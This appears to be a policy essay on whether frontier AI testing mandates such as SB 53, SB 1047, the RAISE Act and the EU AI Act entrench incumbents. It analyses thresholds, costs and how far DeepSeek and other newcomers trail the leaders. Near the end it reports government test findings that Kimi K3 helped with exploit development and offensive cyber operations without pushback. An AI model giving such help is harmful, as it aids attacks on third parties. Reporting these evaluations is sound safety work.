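Here *q* is the probability of a permanent block, and the company has already spent all its money when the block comes. A temporary block does less harm, but at 5 million dollars a week, a single 90-day suspension like the one in the FRONTIER Act would still cost the entrant about 64 million dollars.

The risk of a block is a bigger burden than the testing bill, but it isn't a fixed cost. The expected loss is the chance of a block, *q*, times the value of the model, so companies with more valuable models stand to lose more. Incumbents might also face a higher *q*, since the most capable models are the most likely to be dangerous. But they have older models to sell during a block, and probably better lawyers. If the authorities block a model that would have helped someone build a biological weapon, the law has served its purpose. The critics' case therefore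 depends on mistaken blocks, and nobody knows how common those would be.

Passing the tests wouldn't end the legal risk either. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they comply with the new rules, and the blogger thezvi strongly agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A company would face both risks, although a good test record might help it show a court that it took reasonable care.

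### Companies that already test

Critics also argue that a mandate can favor incumbents even if none of these burdens is very large, because leading developers already test their models. thezvi thinks it would be "insane" for a major laboratory to release a model without testing it, and says the same about skipping third-party tests. A mandate therefore adds little to these developers' release time or testing bill. A four-week mandate would not delay an incumbent that already waits four weeks for its own results, but it would add four weeks for a rival that would have released its model immediately. The incumbent might reasonably support such a law just to slow the rival down.

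Defenders reply that the unfairness arises without a mandate, when a careful company delays its release to test and loses customers to a careless one. In the last row of the table, the incumbent finishes three weeks after the entrant but releases seven weeks after it, because only the incumbent stops to test. Seven weeks is the median tenure at the top. A mandate would make both companies wait to test before release.

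Amodei has made similar arguments for some time. In June 2025 he said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had policies of disclosing their safety tests, but that their incentives to do so might change as models became more powerful, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. In November he added that the public is endangered if even one company backs away from its voluntary commitments, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

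Amodei's own account of the market complicates this. He believes in a "Race to the Top", in which careful companies attract better staff and their competitors copy them to keep up. If that effect is strong, a careful company recovers some of what it loses through caution and needs less help from the law. But he also says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The latest example is a delay of at least six weeks to its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in general releases, but Amodei announced a delay to pretraining. Anthropic had completed the largest share offering in history two weeks earlier, so it could afford a delay that few entrants could.

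Whether the defenders' reply succeeds depends on why the rival is faster. If the rival saves four weeks by skipping checks that would have caught a real danger, it gains its advantage by putting the public at risk, and the law does not harm worthwhile competition by removing that advantage. But if the rival has found a quicker way to show that its model is safe, or if its model is harmless, the mandate removes an advantage that the rival earned, especially if the law copies the procedures that incumbents already use.

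The careless rival could also be an established company. thezvi names xAI and Meta as companies that could game a mandatory risk report if they chose to, and both are rich enough that the cost of testing wouldn't matter. He adds that Anthropic itself wrote one safety document to satisfy California's SB 53 and keeps another as its real policy. He supports mandatory tests but doubts they would be effective. If he is right, a careless company could pass the required tests in a few days and still release its model before a careful one.

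## Do the obligations reach only firms that are already large?

Defenders of testing mandates also reply that legislators have set the coverage thresholds so high that a newcomer faces little of the testing, delay and legal risk until it has become a large company itself. If they are right, most of the cash-strapped entrants in the critics' argument would fall outside the mandates.

### Where the laws draw their lines

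The main rules all set a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, at either 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Some use only that threshold, while others add a financial threshold and impose their full duties only on companies that meet both. Adding the second threshold can reduce the number of companies subject to the full duties but can't increase it. Suppose 12 companies have crossed a compute threshold, 8 have crossed a revenue threshold and 5 have crossed both. A law that uses compute alone covers 12 companies, and a law that requires both covers 5.

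The EU AI Act sets its thresholds by compute alone. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, basic documentation and copyright duties start at 10^23 FLOP and the full duties at 10^25. The European AI Office can also place a smaller model in the top tier. There is no revenue test, so a young company with one very large training run has the same duties as Google. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that details measures for meeting the full duties, does not change the thresholds.

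California's vetoed SB 1047 set thresholds for both compute and training cost. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* defines covered models as those trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, at a cost above $100 million in cloud computing prices when training starts. SB 53 uses the company's revenue instead of the model's training cost. Under SB 53, a "large frontier developer" has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A new laboratory that a big company controls therefore counts as large from its first model of that size.

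New York now uses the same two thresholds. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that the amendment replaced an earlier test based on compute spending. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the governor's signature, also includes both thresholds.

Anthropic (2026) proposed a different combination in its June *Advanced AI Framework*. The framework would cover only developers whose models need more than 10^25 FLOP and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

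| Rule | Training compute | Money | What triggers the full duties | Companies known or likely to be covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | Over 10^26 FLOP | Training compute worth over $100 million | Both | OpenAI and xAI, had it become law |
| SB 53 (California) | Over 10^26 FLOP | Revenue over $500 million | Both | OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic; probably Google and Meta |
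| RAISE Act (New York, as amended) | Over 10^26 FLOP | Revenue over $500 million | Both | As for SB 53 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Over 10^26 FLOP | Revenue over $500 million | Both | As for SB 53 |
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | 10^25 FLOP or more | None | Compute, or a decision by the AI Office | OpenAI, xAI, Google, Meta, probably Anthropic and several smaller developers |
| Anthropic's framework (proposal) | Over 10^25 FLOP | AI revenue over $500 million, or AI research spending over $1 billion | Compute and either money test | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic; probably xAI and Meta |

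The last column is partly guesswork because developers rarely publish their training compute. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI was tracking only three models above 10^26 FLOP: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. CSIS concludes that SB 53 would cover only those two developers, which is almost certainly too few. The count omits Anthropic's Mythos, which is so good at finding software vulnerabilities that its restricted release in April 2026 led the White House to consider reviewing models before they launch. Anthropic's separate safety document for SB 53 also suggests that the company considers itself covered.

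### Three companies under the thresholds

Three invented companies show how differently the rules treat newcomers. The first is a startup that sells legal software built on another company's model, which it has fine-tuned with 10^23 FLOP. The second is a laboratory with no revenue and no large affiliate. It spends $1.2 billion a year on research and has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP at a cost of $150 million. The third is a mid-sized developer that has $480 million of revenue, all from AI, and spends $400 million on research. It trained its model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP at a cost of $90 million.

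| Rule | Startup using another company's model | Laboratory with no revenue | Mid-sized developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Not covered | Full duties | Not covered |
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Not covered | Lighter duties | Lighter duties |
| EU AI Act | At most light transparency duties | Full duties | Full duties |
| Anthropic's framework | Not covered | Full duties | Not covered |

The startup is the easy case. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that in New York, companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers. Fine-tuning changes this only if it is enormous, because California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 FLOP on the model themselves. The startup has used a thousandth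 of that. The Illinois wording is looser because it refers to anyone who trains a frontier model with computing power that meets the law's definition, which counts the original training run as well as later fine-tuning. A court would probably not apply it to a company doing a small amount of fine-tuning, but the California wording leaves such companies less exposed.

In the three states, the laboratory faces only the lighter duties, which depend on compute alone. It spends more than a billion dollars a year, but its lack of revenue keeps it out of the "large" category. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) pointed out that every frontier developer in California must publish a transparency report with each new model, whatever its revenue. AGORA's text of the law requires little more than product information from a developer below the revenue threshold: a contact channel, the release date, the languages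 and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. The developer must also report critical safety incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but none of these duties requires it to run tests.

The penalties are also lighter for such a company. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones when a "large frontier developer" breaks the rules. The Illinois bill has the same limits and wording.

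The defenders' reply therefore holds for the state laws, which spare even some companies that are not small. The reply is much weaker for the EU AI Act, which imposes its full duties on both the laboratory and the mid-sized developer. The result is mixed for Anthropic's framework. Its compute threshold is a tenth of California's, but it has no lighter tier, so the mid-sized developer would have fewer obligations than under SB 53. The laboratory would have many more, though it would be exempt if it spent $900 million a year on research instead of $1.2 billion.

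### A tax on incumbents

Defenders go further and argue that these thresholds make a mandate weaken incumbents' position rather than entrench it. If only large companies owe the full duties, the mandate works like a tax on incumbents that their exempt challengers don't pay. In the entry condition from the first section, the compliance cost *F* is close to zero for an exempt newcomer in its first years, while the companies it wants to overtake are already paying.

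New York also charges incumbents directly. Large frontier developers must pay "pro rata" shares of the running costs of the office that administers the RAISE Act, and Illinois plans to collect similar fees. Exempt developers pay neither. The New York law doesn't specify what the shares are proportional to. If, hypothetically, the office cost $10 million a year and five companies split it equally, each would pay $2 million. That is about 0.33% of revenue for a company that has just reached $600 million, but about 0.003% for one that earns $60 billion. Basing the shares on revenue would avoid this disparity.

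However, the tax is too small to help entrants much. The illustrative $5 million testing programme would cost a company with $10 billion in revenue only 0.05 percent of that revenue. Defenders can't argue both that testing is too cheap to deter a newcomer and that it seriously handicaps an incumbent. Their better argument is that the exemption removes most of the harm to entrants.

A mandatory wait that applied only to incumbents would be different, because entrants could gain several weeks on them with each model, a real advantage when leads are so short. Critics could then object that the law is unfair to incumbents, but hardly that it entrenches them.

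### The dispute over startups and SB 1047

Supporters of California's SB 1047 argued in 2024 that startups had nothing to fear from the bill. A commentary in CalMatters (2024) said that it applied only to companies spending hundreds of millions on the most advanced models, and that most startups and researchers would "feel no impact". thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, put the threshold at $100 million of compute for training a model, or $10 million for fine-tuning one that had already cost that much to train. Below those amounts, only some whistleblower protections and some rules for companies that rent out very large computer clusters would apply.

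The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) rejected this in a letter of 2 August to the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener. The firm had a financial interest, since its funds held stakes in nearly 100 AI developers, but it also had good information about what such companies spend. It called the thresholds "arbitrary and shifting" and gave three main reasons.

The firm argued that $100 million was no longer a lot of money in AI because even early-stage startups routinely had training costs above it. As evidence, it cited startups that had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. But the bill counted only the cost of compute for a single model, and a company can raise that much without spending $100 million on one model's compute. Some young companies would surely still have crossed the threshold. The two sides were partly disagreeing about what counts as a startup. A two-year-old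 company that spends $150 million on one training run is a startup by age but hardly a small business, and it is the kind of entrant that might challenge the leaders. CalMatters was right that most startups would be unaffected, but critics of entrenchment care mainly about the few that would be affected.

The letter's second complaint was about fine-tuning. In the version that Andreessen Horowitz quoted, a company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP created a new covered model however little it spent, and the definition of "derivatives" had no threshold. The firm concluded that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model in any way, including startups that rely on open-source models. This was a fair reading of a badly drafted clause, and legislators fixed much of the problem. The later text in AGORA's database adds the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning,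 and according to thezvi, the original developer remained responsible for smaller modifications.

Finally, the firm objected that a new state agency could change the thresholds from 2027 with no limits on its discretion. A later version narrowed that power as well. The law blog Inside Global Tech explained that the agency could adjust the compute threshold but not the dollar threshold, which would rise with inflation. A startup that stayed below $100 million would therefore have stayed exempt whatever the agency decided about compute.

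Opponents of SB 1047 also disagreed about how it would hurt startups. Andreessen Horowitz worried about startups that modify other people's models. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* claimed that the bill discriminated against startups because it was harder on original frontier models than on derivative models, which the trade group said large companies prefer. Each group may have described a few startups correctly, but they can't both be right about the bill's main effect on startups.

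SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act go further towards answering the objection about young companies because they take revenue into account. Revenue distinguishes an entrant from an incumbent much better than training cost does, because an entrant has to pay for training before it can earn anything.

### How many models have crossed the lines?

Andreessen Horowitz also made a forecast that can now be checked. It counted at least three models above 3 × 10^25 FLOP in mid-2024, up from none 16 months earlier. It predicted that the number of models covered by SB 1047 would "likely at least triple within the year", which means nine or more by August 2025.

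The firm used the wrong threshold. In the bill, 3 × 10^25 applied to the compute used to *fine-tune* a model that was already covered. Developers had used that much compute to train the three models on the firm's list (Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and probably GPT-4) from scratch. The threshold for training from scratch was 10^26, which no publicly known model had yet crossed.

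By May 2026, Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10^26 FLOP and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26, so between three and eighteen were above 3 × 10^25. The forecast of nine is well inside that range and may have been accurate for the threshold it used. At 10^26, the threshold that would have triggered duties, the known count rose from zero to three in nearly two years, and two companies had trained all three models. Even if the true number is several times higher, it is far below the "large number of startups" that the letter predicted the law would soon cover.

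The next few years could look different. The letter cited an Epoch AI estimate that the compute used to train AI models grows 4.1-fold a year. A developer whose best model used 10^25 FLOP in May 2026 would then need about 20 months to reach 10^26:

ln 10 ÷ ln 4.1 ≈ 1.6 years

If the developers of all fifteen models kept up that pace, each would cross California's compute threshold by early 2028. Some won't keep it up, and several of the models share a developer. But a threshold that only a few leaders had crossed in 2025 could by then cover most serious developers, leaving the revenue test as nearly the only protection for entrants.

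### When computing gets cheaper

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, argued that small firms will reach any fixed compute threshold as computing gets cheaper. According to the Carnegie Endowment, critics of SB 1047 similarly feared that its threshold would eventually cover routine AI development. Andreessen Horowitz compared the bill to American export controls from the 1990s, which restricted sales of "supercomputers" less powerful than a modern phone.

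Some rough numbers show where this argument works. Suppose that 10^26 FLOP cost $100 million in 2024, as the pairing of SB 1047's two lines suggests, and that the price halves every two years, in line with Moore's law. After *t* years the cost in millions of dollars is:

100 × 2^(−*t*/2)

That gives $25 million in 2028 and about $6 million in 2032. Training a model at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cost a tenth as much, or roughly $600,000 in 2032, which a small startup could afford. Ng is right about any law that relies only on a fixed compute threshold. Defenders of the EU's law have to reply that officials will raise the threshold in time, but a company planning a training run several years ahead can't be sure that they will.

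The argument from falling prices fails against a law that also sets a minimum training cost. As computing gets cheaper, a company needs more of it to spend $100 million, about 16 times as much in 2032 as in 2024. A startup that kept its budget at $10 million would never reach SB 1047's cost threshold, however much compute it bought. Andreessen Horowitz predicted that startups would cross the thresholds because prices would fall and training budgets would rise. Falling prices would help a startup reach the compute threshold, but only higher spending could take it past both.

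Cheaper chips won't bring small firms under SB 53's revenue test either, but the law's lighter duties depend on compute alone, so by the 2030s many small developers might have to publish California's short transparency report. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions so that "frontier developer" still means a company at the frontier and "large" still means well-resourced. The legislature would have to pass any change.

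Inflation slowly extends SB 53 to smaller firms because the law's revenue threshold is fixed at $500 million. With 3 percent inflation a year, that threshold would be worth about $370 million in today's money after ten years. Anthropic's version avoids this because it rises with prices.

### Growing past a line

A successful entrant won't stay exempt, and a company that expects to cross a threshold might stop just short of it. Brookings raised this concern about SB 53, describing a regulatory cliff at its compute or revenue threshold.

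The strength of that reason depends on how much crossing the threshold would cost. Suppose the mid-sized developer with $480 million of revenue makes 10 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales. If crossing $500 million adds $5 million a year in costs, the developer needs another $50 million of sales, or $550 million in total, to break even. A company that could reach at most $530 million would do better to stop at $500 million, while one that expects to reach $600 million would do better to keep growing. If the law also imposed a four-week wait that cost $20 million for each yearly model, the break-even point would rise to $750 million, and the developer would have a much stronger reason to stop.

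Few frontier developers are likely to stay in that narrow band for long. A company with $480 million in revenue that grows by 50 percent a year would reach $720 million a year later. xAI started in 2023 and had passed 10^26 FLOP by 2025. Investors fund such companies in the hope of billions in revenue, so they would not want a chief executive to turn customers away to save $5 million.

Avoiding the compute threshold is more plausible, because a developer can choose the size of its training run. It would have to stay far enough below the threshold to allow for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which the state laws also count towards the total. But a developer that stopped at 9 × 10^25 FLOP would avoid even the lighter duties, whatever its revenue. Its model would probably be weaker as a result, unless it had found a more efficient way to train. The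 rule on affiliates would prevent a developer from avoiding the revenue threshold by moving its laboratory into a subsidiary.

Critics can also point out that investors consider the years after an exemption ends. At a discount rate of 15 percent, paying $5 million every year forever is equivalent to paying about $33 million now. If the payments start three years later, the equivalent falls to $22 million, so a three-year exemption removes only about a third of the burden. This is a good objection to the claim that exempt entrants face no cost. But most ventures fail and never pay anything, and a company that succeeds starts paying only when $5 million is at most 1 percent of its revenue.

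The laws also give companies some time to prepare. The revenue test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a developer that first passes $500 million in 2028 becomes subject to the full duties in 2029. In the engrossed Illinois bill, the duty to hire an auditor starts in January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

### Costs that reach exempt firms

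Duties on a supplier may still affect an exempt company, most simply through higher prices. If a developer with $10 billion of revenue passed the whole $5 million on to its customers, a startup that pays it $1 million a year for access to a model would pay $500 more, which is too little to matter.

Restrictions on use could matter more. SB 1047 would have required developers and the operators of computing clusters to check who their customers were, according to CSIS, and it would have imposed duties to shut models down. Andreessen Horowitz warned that startups could suddenly lose a model they depended on if the state's attorney general ordered its developer to switch it off. Any law that lets the authorities block a model already on sale could likewise force startups to switch suppliers quickly.

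SB 1047's rules on derivatives might also have discouraged companies from releasing open models, because a developer that remains responsible for what others do with its model has a reason to keep control of it. Startups that now modify open models for free would then have had to pay for access to closed ones, a serious burden even though the bill imposed no duties on the startups themselves. SB 53 and the RAISE Act create much less of this risk because they impose duties only on frontier developers and don't include SB 1047's shutdown requirement.

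Customers can also impose similar requirements on exempt firms. A bank that reads a large developer's safety report may ask an exempt competitor for a similar report before signing a contract. No statute can easily prevent that, although the bank might have asked for a report without any law.

### Could legislatures lower the thresholds?

The remaining worry is that exemptions won't last, because a legislature can start by regulating only the largest companies and add smaller ones once the system exists. So far the states have mostly raised their thresholds. In July 2025, SB 53 had a compute threshold but no revenue threshold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) proposed adding one at $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller startups. By September, amendments had raised the figure to $500 million and removed the attorney general's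 power to change the definition of a covered developer. The Assembly committee recorded that both changes were made to address opponents' concerns.

New York narrowed its law in the same way. An analysis on JD Supra describes the original RAISE Act as covering companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. The act also covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained on the output of larger ones, if they cost more than $5 million. The amendment dropped both spending thresholds. The laboratory with no revenue would have owed the full duties under the original version.

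Lobbying has gone in one direction for two years, but that could change over the next ten. California's legislature said in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that it may then need to legislate again. According to CSIS, Michigan is considering a bill with much lower thresholds of $5 million of compute for a model and $100 million for a developer's models over 12 months. Anthropic wants an agency to review the criteria at least once a year and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense. Such a threshold could cover a dangerous model from a company of any size.

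The duties can also grow even if the thresholds don't change. New York's office may consider additional reporting and publication requirements under its rule-making power. These wouldn't affect an exempt company at first, but they would raise its compliance costs if it later crossed the threshold.

Who can change a threshold therefore matters as much as where it is set now. In California and New York, the revenue threshold stays the same until the legislature votes to change it, and the bill would give an entrant advance notice. In the EU, the AI Office can place a particular model in the top tier without new legislation, so a company whose models are trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can be less sure of staying exempt.

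## What does DeepSeek's rise show about barriers to entry?

Defenders of testing mandates also reply that new companies keep entering the market. DeepSeek was little known outside the industry until January 2025, when it released R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones on many tests. Other companies have since come close to the frontier too. Defenders conclude that the market is open and that mandates haven't closed it. These examples support the first conclusion fairly well but are very little evidence for the second.

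### What DeepSeek spent

Much of the reply's appeal comes from the $5.576 million training cost that *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives for V3, the model R1 was built on. DeepSeek calculated this by multiplying 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pretraining took 2.664 million of those hours. That figure is plausible, since *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general scaling formulas to predict about 2.5 million hours for a model of that size.

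DeepSeek stated that the total excludes earlier research and trial experiments. It also leaves out salaries, since it covers only chip rental. DeepSeek used a model from its R1 series to help teach V3 to reason, and developing that model almost certainly took more than the 5,000 hours the company counted for that stage of V3's training.

Training R1 added little to the cost of V3, its base model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists 147,000 further chip-hours, or $294,000. This came on top of roughly $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Outside estimates of V3's actual cost range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*.

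Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated DeepSeek's total spending in *DeepSeek Debates*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, with servers worth about $1.6 billion and operating costs of $944 million. They were confident that it had invested more than $500 million in chips alone. These are outsiders' estimates. DeepSeek also shares the chips with High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that created and financed it, so the whole $1.6 billion should not be attributed to V3. V3's training run used only 2,048 chips, about 4 percent of the estimated stock, but at the $30,000 a chip assumed in an earlier example, buying them would cost $61 million, 11 times the published training cost.

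DeepSeek's case supports different conclusions depending on which cost figure is used. The illustrative $5 million testing programme equals about 90 percent of the published cost of V3, but 8 percent of the price of the cluster and 1 percent of a $500 million investment in chips. Spread over four years, that investment comes to $125 million a year, and a year of testing would add only 4 percent. If a newcomer needs only $6 million, entry is easy but testing nearly doubles the bill, whereas if it needs $500 million, testing adds little but few newcomers can raise the money. The larger figure is closer to the truth, so DeepSeek is better evidence that testing is affordable than that anyone can enter the market.

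### How close the newcomers have come

DeepSeek's V4 Pro is much larger than V3, and the company trained it on 33 trillion tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), up from 14.8 trillion for V3. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company used reasoning tests to estimate how far the model trailed the leaders. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) independently tested V4 Pro in five fields, including software engineering and mathematics.

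Other measurements cover open-weight models in general, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download and run. Epoch AI compares the best of them with the best closed models on its capabilities index, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a separate result for cyber skills. The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own cyber tests, which it reports in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

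| Source | What it compared with the leaders | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4* | V4 Pro on reasoning | About 3 to 6 |
| CAISI | V4 Pro in five fields | About 8 |
| Epoch AI | Best open models since January 2026, general index | 4 on average |
| Epoch AI | Best open models in October 2026, cyber | 6 to 7 |
| AISI | V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2, cyber | 4 to 7 |

The choice of tests explains part of the spread. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI committed to its list of tests in advance and included some that developers couldn't have practised on. V4 Pro scored 90 percent on a well-known set of graduate science questions, close to the 96 percent that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored, but on a private software engineering test it scored 44 percent, against 78 percent for GPT-5.5.

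CAISI also combined the results on one scale, where every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 got 1,260 points and V4 Pro about 800, so their odds differ by a factor of

3^(460 ÷ 200) ≈ 12.5

GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. That is a big gap, given that many people say V4 Pro has reached the frontier.

*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Doubling Epoch AI's estimate of four months gives eight, the same as CAISI's result, though the match may be a coincidence. The analysis also notes that private tests can overstate the gap, because testers often rent open models from outside hosts, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is.

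It is hard to tell whether newcomers are gaining. Epoch AI's estimate of the average gap rose from three months to four. On AISI's cyber tests, the gap shrank from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months now. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, using external data, describes a general gap that had narrowed over two years to between four and eight months. Patel and colleagues predicted in January 2025 that the gap would widen as the leaders learned to scale up reasoning models. The later figures don't clearly confirm or refute that prediction.

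These measurements don't directly compare newcomers with incumbents. Meta, an incumbent, has released open models, and xAI, a newcomer, keeps its best models closed. Still, most of the strong open models named here come from challengers, so the figures are a reasonable proxy for that comparison.

The median lead at the top of Epoch AI's index lasts about seven weeks, so a company four months (about 17 weeks) behind trails by more than twice the typical lead. On this evidence, DeepSeek and its Chinese rivals are fast followers, and defenders of testing mandates should claim only that newcomers have come close to the frontier.

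A follower can still put pressure on a leader's prices. V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared them. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody had used R1 for economically valuable work, surely an exaggeration. But they judged GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's $65 billion in annualised revenue. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, makes a similar point about the leaders in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*: "They don't have huge moats". If he is right, the leaders have something to gain from rules that slow challengers down, so critics can also cite evidence of competition to argue that the leaders have a motive to support such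 rules.

### The other newcomers

Zhipu, now called Z.ai, has released models since 2021, so it is hardly a new entrant. Its revenue was $105 million in 2025. It listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion, and by mid-July its market value was about $65 billion, according to CAISI's (2026) assessment of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 model. CAISI judged the model about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025.

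Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored higher than any previous open model on offensive cyber tasks in a joint test by AISI and CAISI. It still scored far below the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Xiaomi, the phone maker, now also develops open models and can pay for them from its other businesses. Mistral, a French company founded in 2023, is the best-known European challenger, but it is not among the leaders on any of the measurements above. xAI, the American example, has the best claim to have reached the frontier because it has done training runs above 10^26 FLOP, funded by billions of dollars from investors.

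### Most of this happened before the duties applied

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws don't take effect until January 2027. DeepSeek's breakthrough therefore can't show that any of these laws leaves entry unharmed.

Western testing laws imposed almost no compliance cost (*F* in the first section's entry condition) on DeepSeek when it entered. Its entry shows only that expected earnings, *V*, exceeded the cost of building and selling the model, *K*, for one company. We would need to know the size of that difference to tell whether a mandate would have stopped DeepSeek.

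V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 all came out in 2026, when some duties applied. But their developers are in China, where European and Californian officials would struggle to enforce those duties, and anyone can download the models. The EU could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. It is too early to say what these companies would do if compliance became unavoidable.

Mistral is a better test than DeepSeek because the EU's rules apply to it at home. In September 2025, a month after the AI Act's duties began, it raised 1.7 billion euros at a valuation of 11.7 billion. Its investors clearly didn't think the law made a European developer a hopeless investment. But Mistral was already two years old, and nobody can observe how much it would have raised without the law.

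Lists of successful newcomers also have a selection problem, because they leave out any company that abandoned its plans over compliance costs and never released a model. A list of ten newcomers would look the same whether those costs had deterred no other companies or ten.

DeepSeek's success despite US export controls on chips gives the defenders of testing mandates little support. The controls were meant to hold Chinese developers back, a much harsher aim than that of any testing mandate, but DeepSeek got chips before the controls restricted them. Nvidia confirmed that DeepSeek received its H800s before the restrictions on them took effect, according to The Decoder, and Patel and colleagues attribute the size of DeepSeek's chip stock to the lag in the controls. DeepSeek also released R1 before the testing mandates applied.

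### China's filing rules as a test case

DeepSeek was regulated in China. Since August 2023, the country's interim measures on generative AI have required companies to complete a security assessment and an algorithm filing if they offer the public a service that can influence public opinion. In practice, this covers almost any general chatbot, and companies wait for the authorities to accept the filing before a full launch. This comes close to requiring permission, so it is stricter in form than anything in SB 53.

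The tests mostly concern content. The technical standard in use when R1 appeared listed 31 risks, including violations of "core socialist values", discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. It required a company to check at least 4,000 samples of its training data by hand and find at least 96 percent acceptable. The company also had to ask the model at least 1,000 questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90 percent. On separate question sets, the model had to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer.

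These tests require little labor. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each of the 4,000 samples and 1,000 answers (a pace chosen for illustration), the work would take about 420 hours, or ten weeks. Waiting for officials is probably a greater burden. The first group of chatbots, including Zhipu's, opened to the public on 31 August 2023, about two weeks after the rules took effect, but their developers had been preparing for longer. Later applicants have described waits of several months.

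DeepSeek's chatbot serves the Chinese public, so these rules apply to it. The company presumably completed the process, since it could hardly have run such a prominent service openly otherwise, but how long its approval took is unclear. The wait mattered less than it would under the American AI Security Act, because the Chinese measures don't apply to developing a model without offering it to the public in China. DeepSeek could continue research and training while officials reviewed its chatbot.

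Chinese assessors check what a model tells an ordinary user, and a model can pass by refusing. Dangerous-capability evaluators instead try to find the most that a model can do when skilled people use it, often with its safeguards removed. This kind of testing requires virologists, hackers and long agent tasks.

Kimi K3 shows that one kind of test covers little of what the other does. Moonshot's chatbot comes under the same filing rules, yet AISI and CAISI found that K3 helped with exploit development and offensive cyber operations without pushback. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind the leaders in ability but far behind on safety. Some newcomers may therefore have come close to the frontier partly by skipping work that a mandate would make them pay for.

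China's rules are evidence against the extreme claim that any compulsory check before launch stops newcomers from succeeding, since DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu all grew under one. They also had an advantage that an American entrant wouldn't have, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots in China. A slow approval could delay DeepSeek in competing with its Chinese rivals, which faced the same process, but DeepSeek couldn't lose its home market to the American leaders.

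### Learning from the leaders

Newcomers may catch up partly by training their models on the outputs of the leading companies' models, a technique called distillation. DeepSeek showed how well distillation can work using its own R1 model. It fine-tuned six smaller open models on 800,000 samples, most of them reasoning examples produced with R1's help, and the smaller models became capable reasoners.

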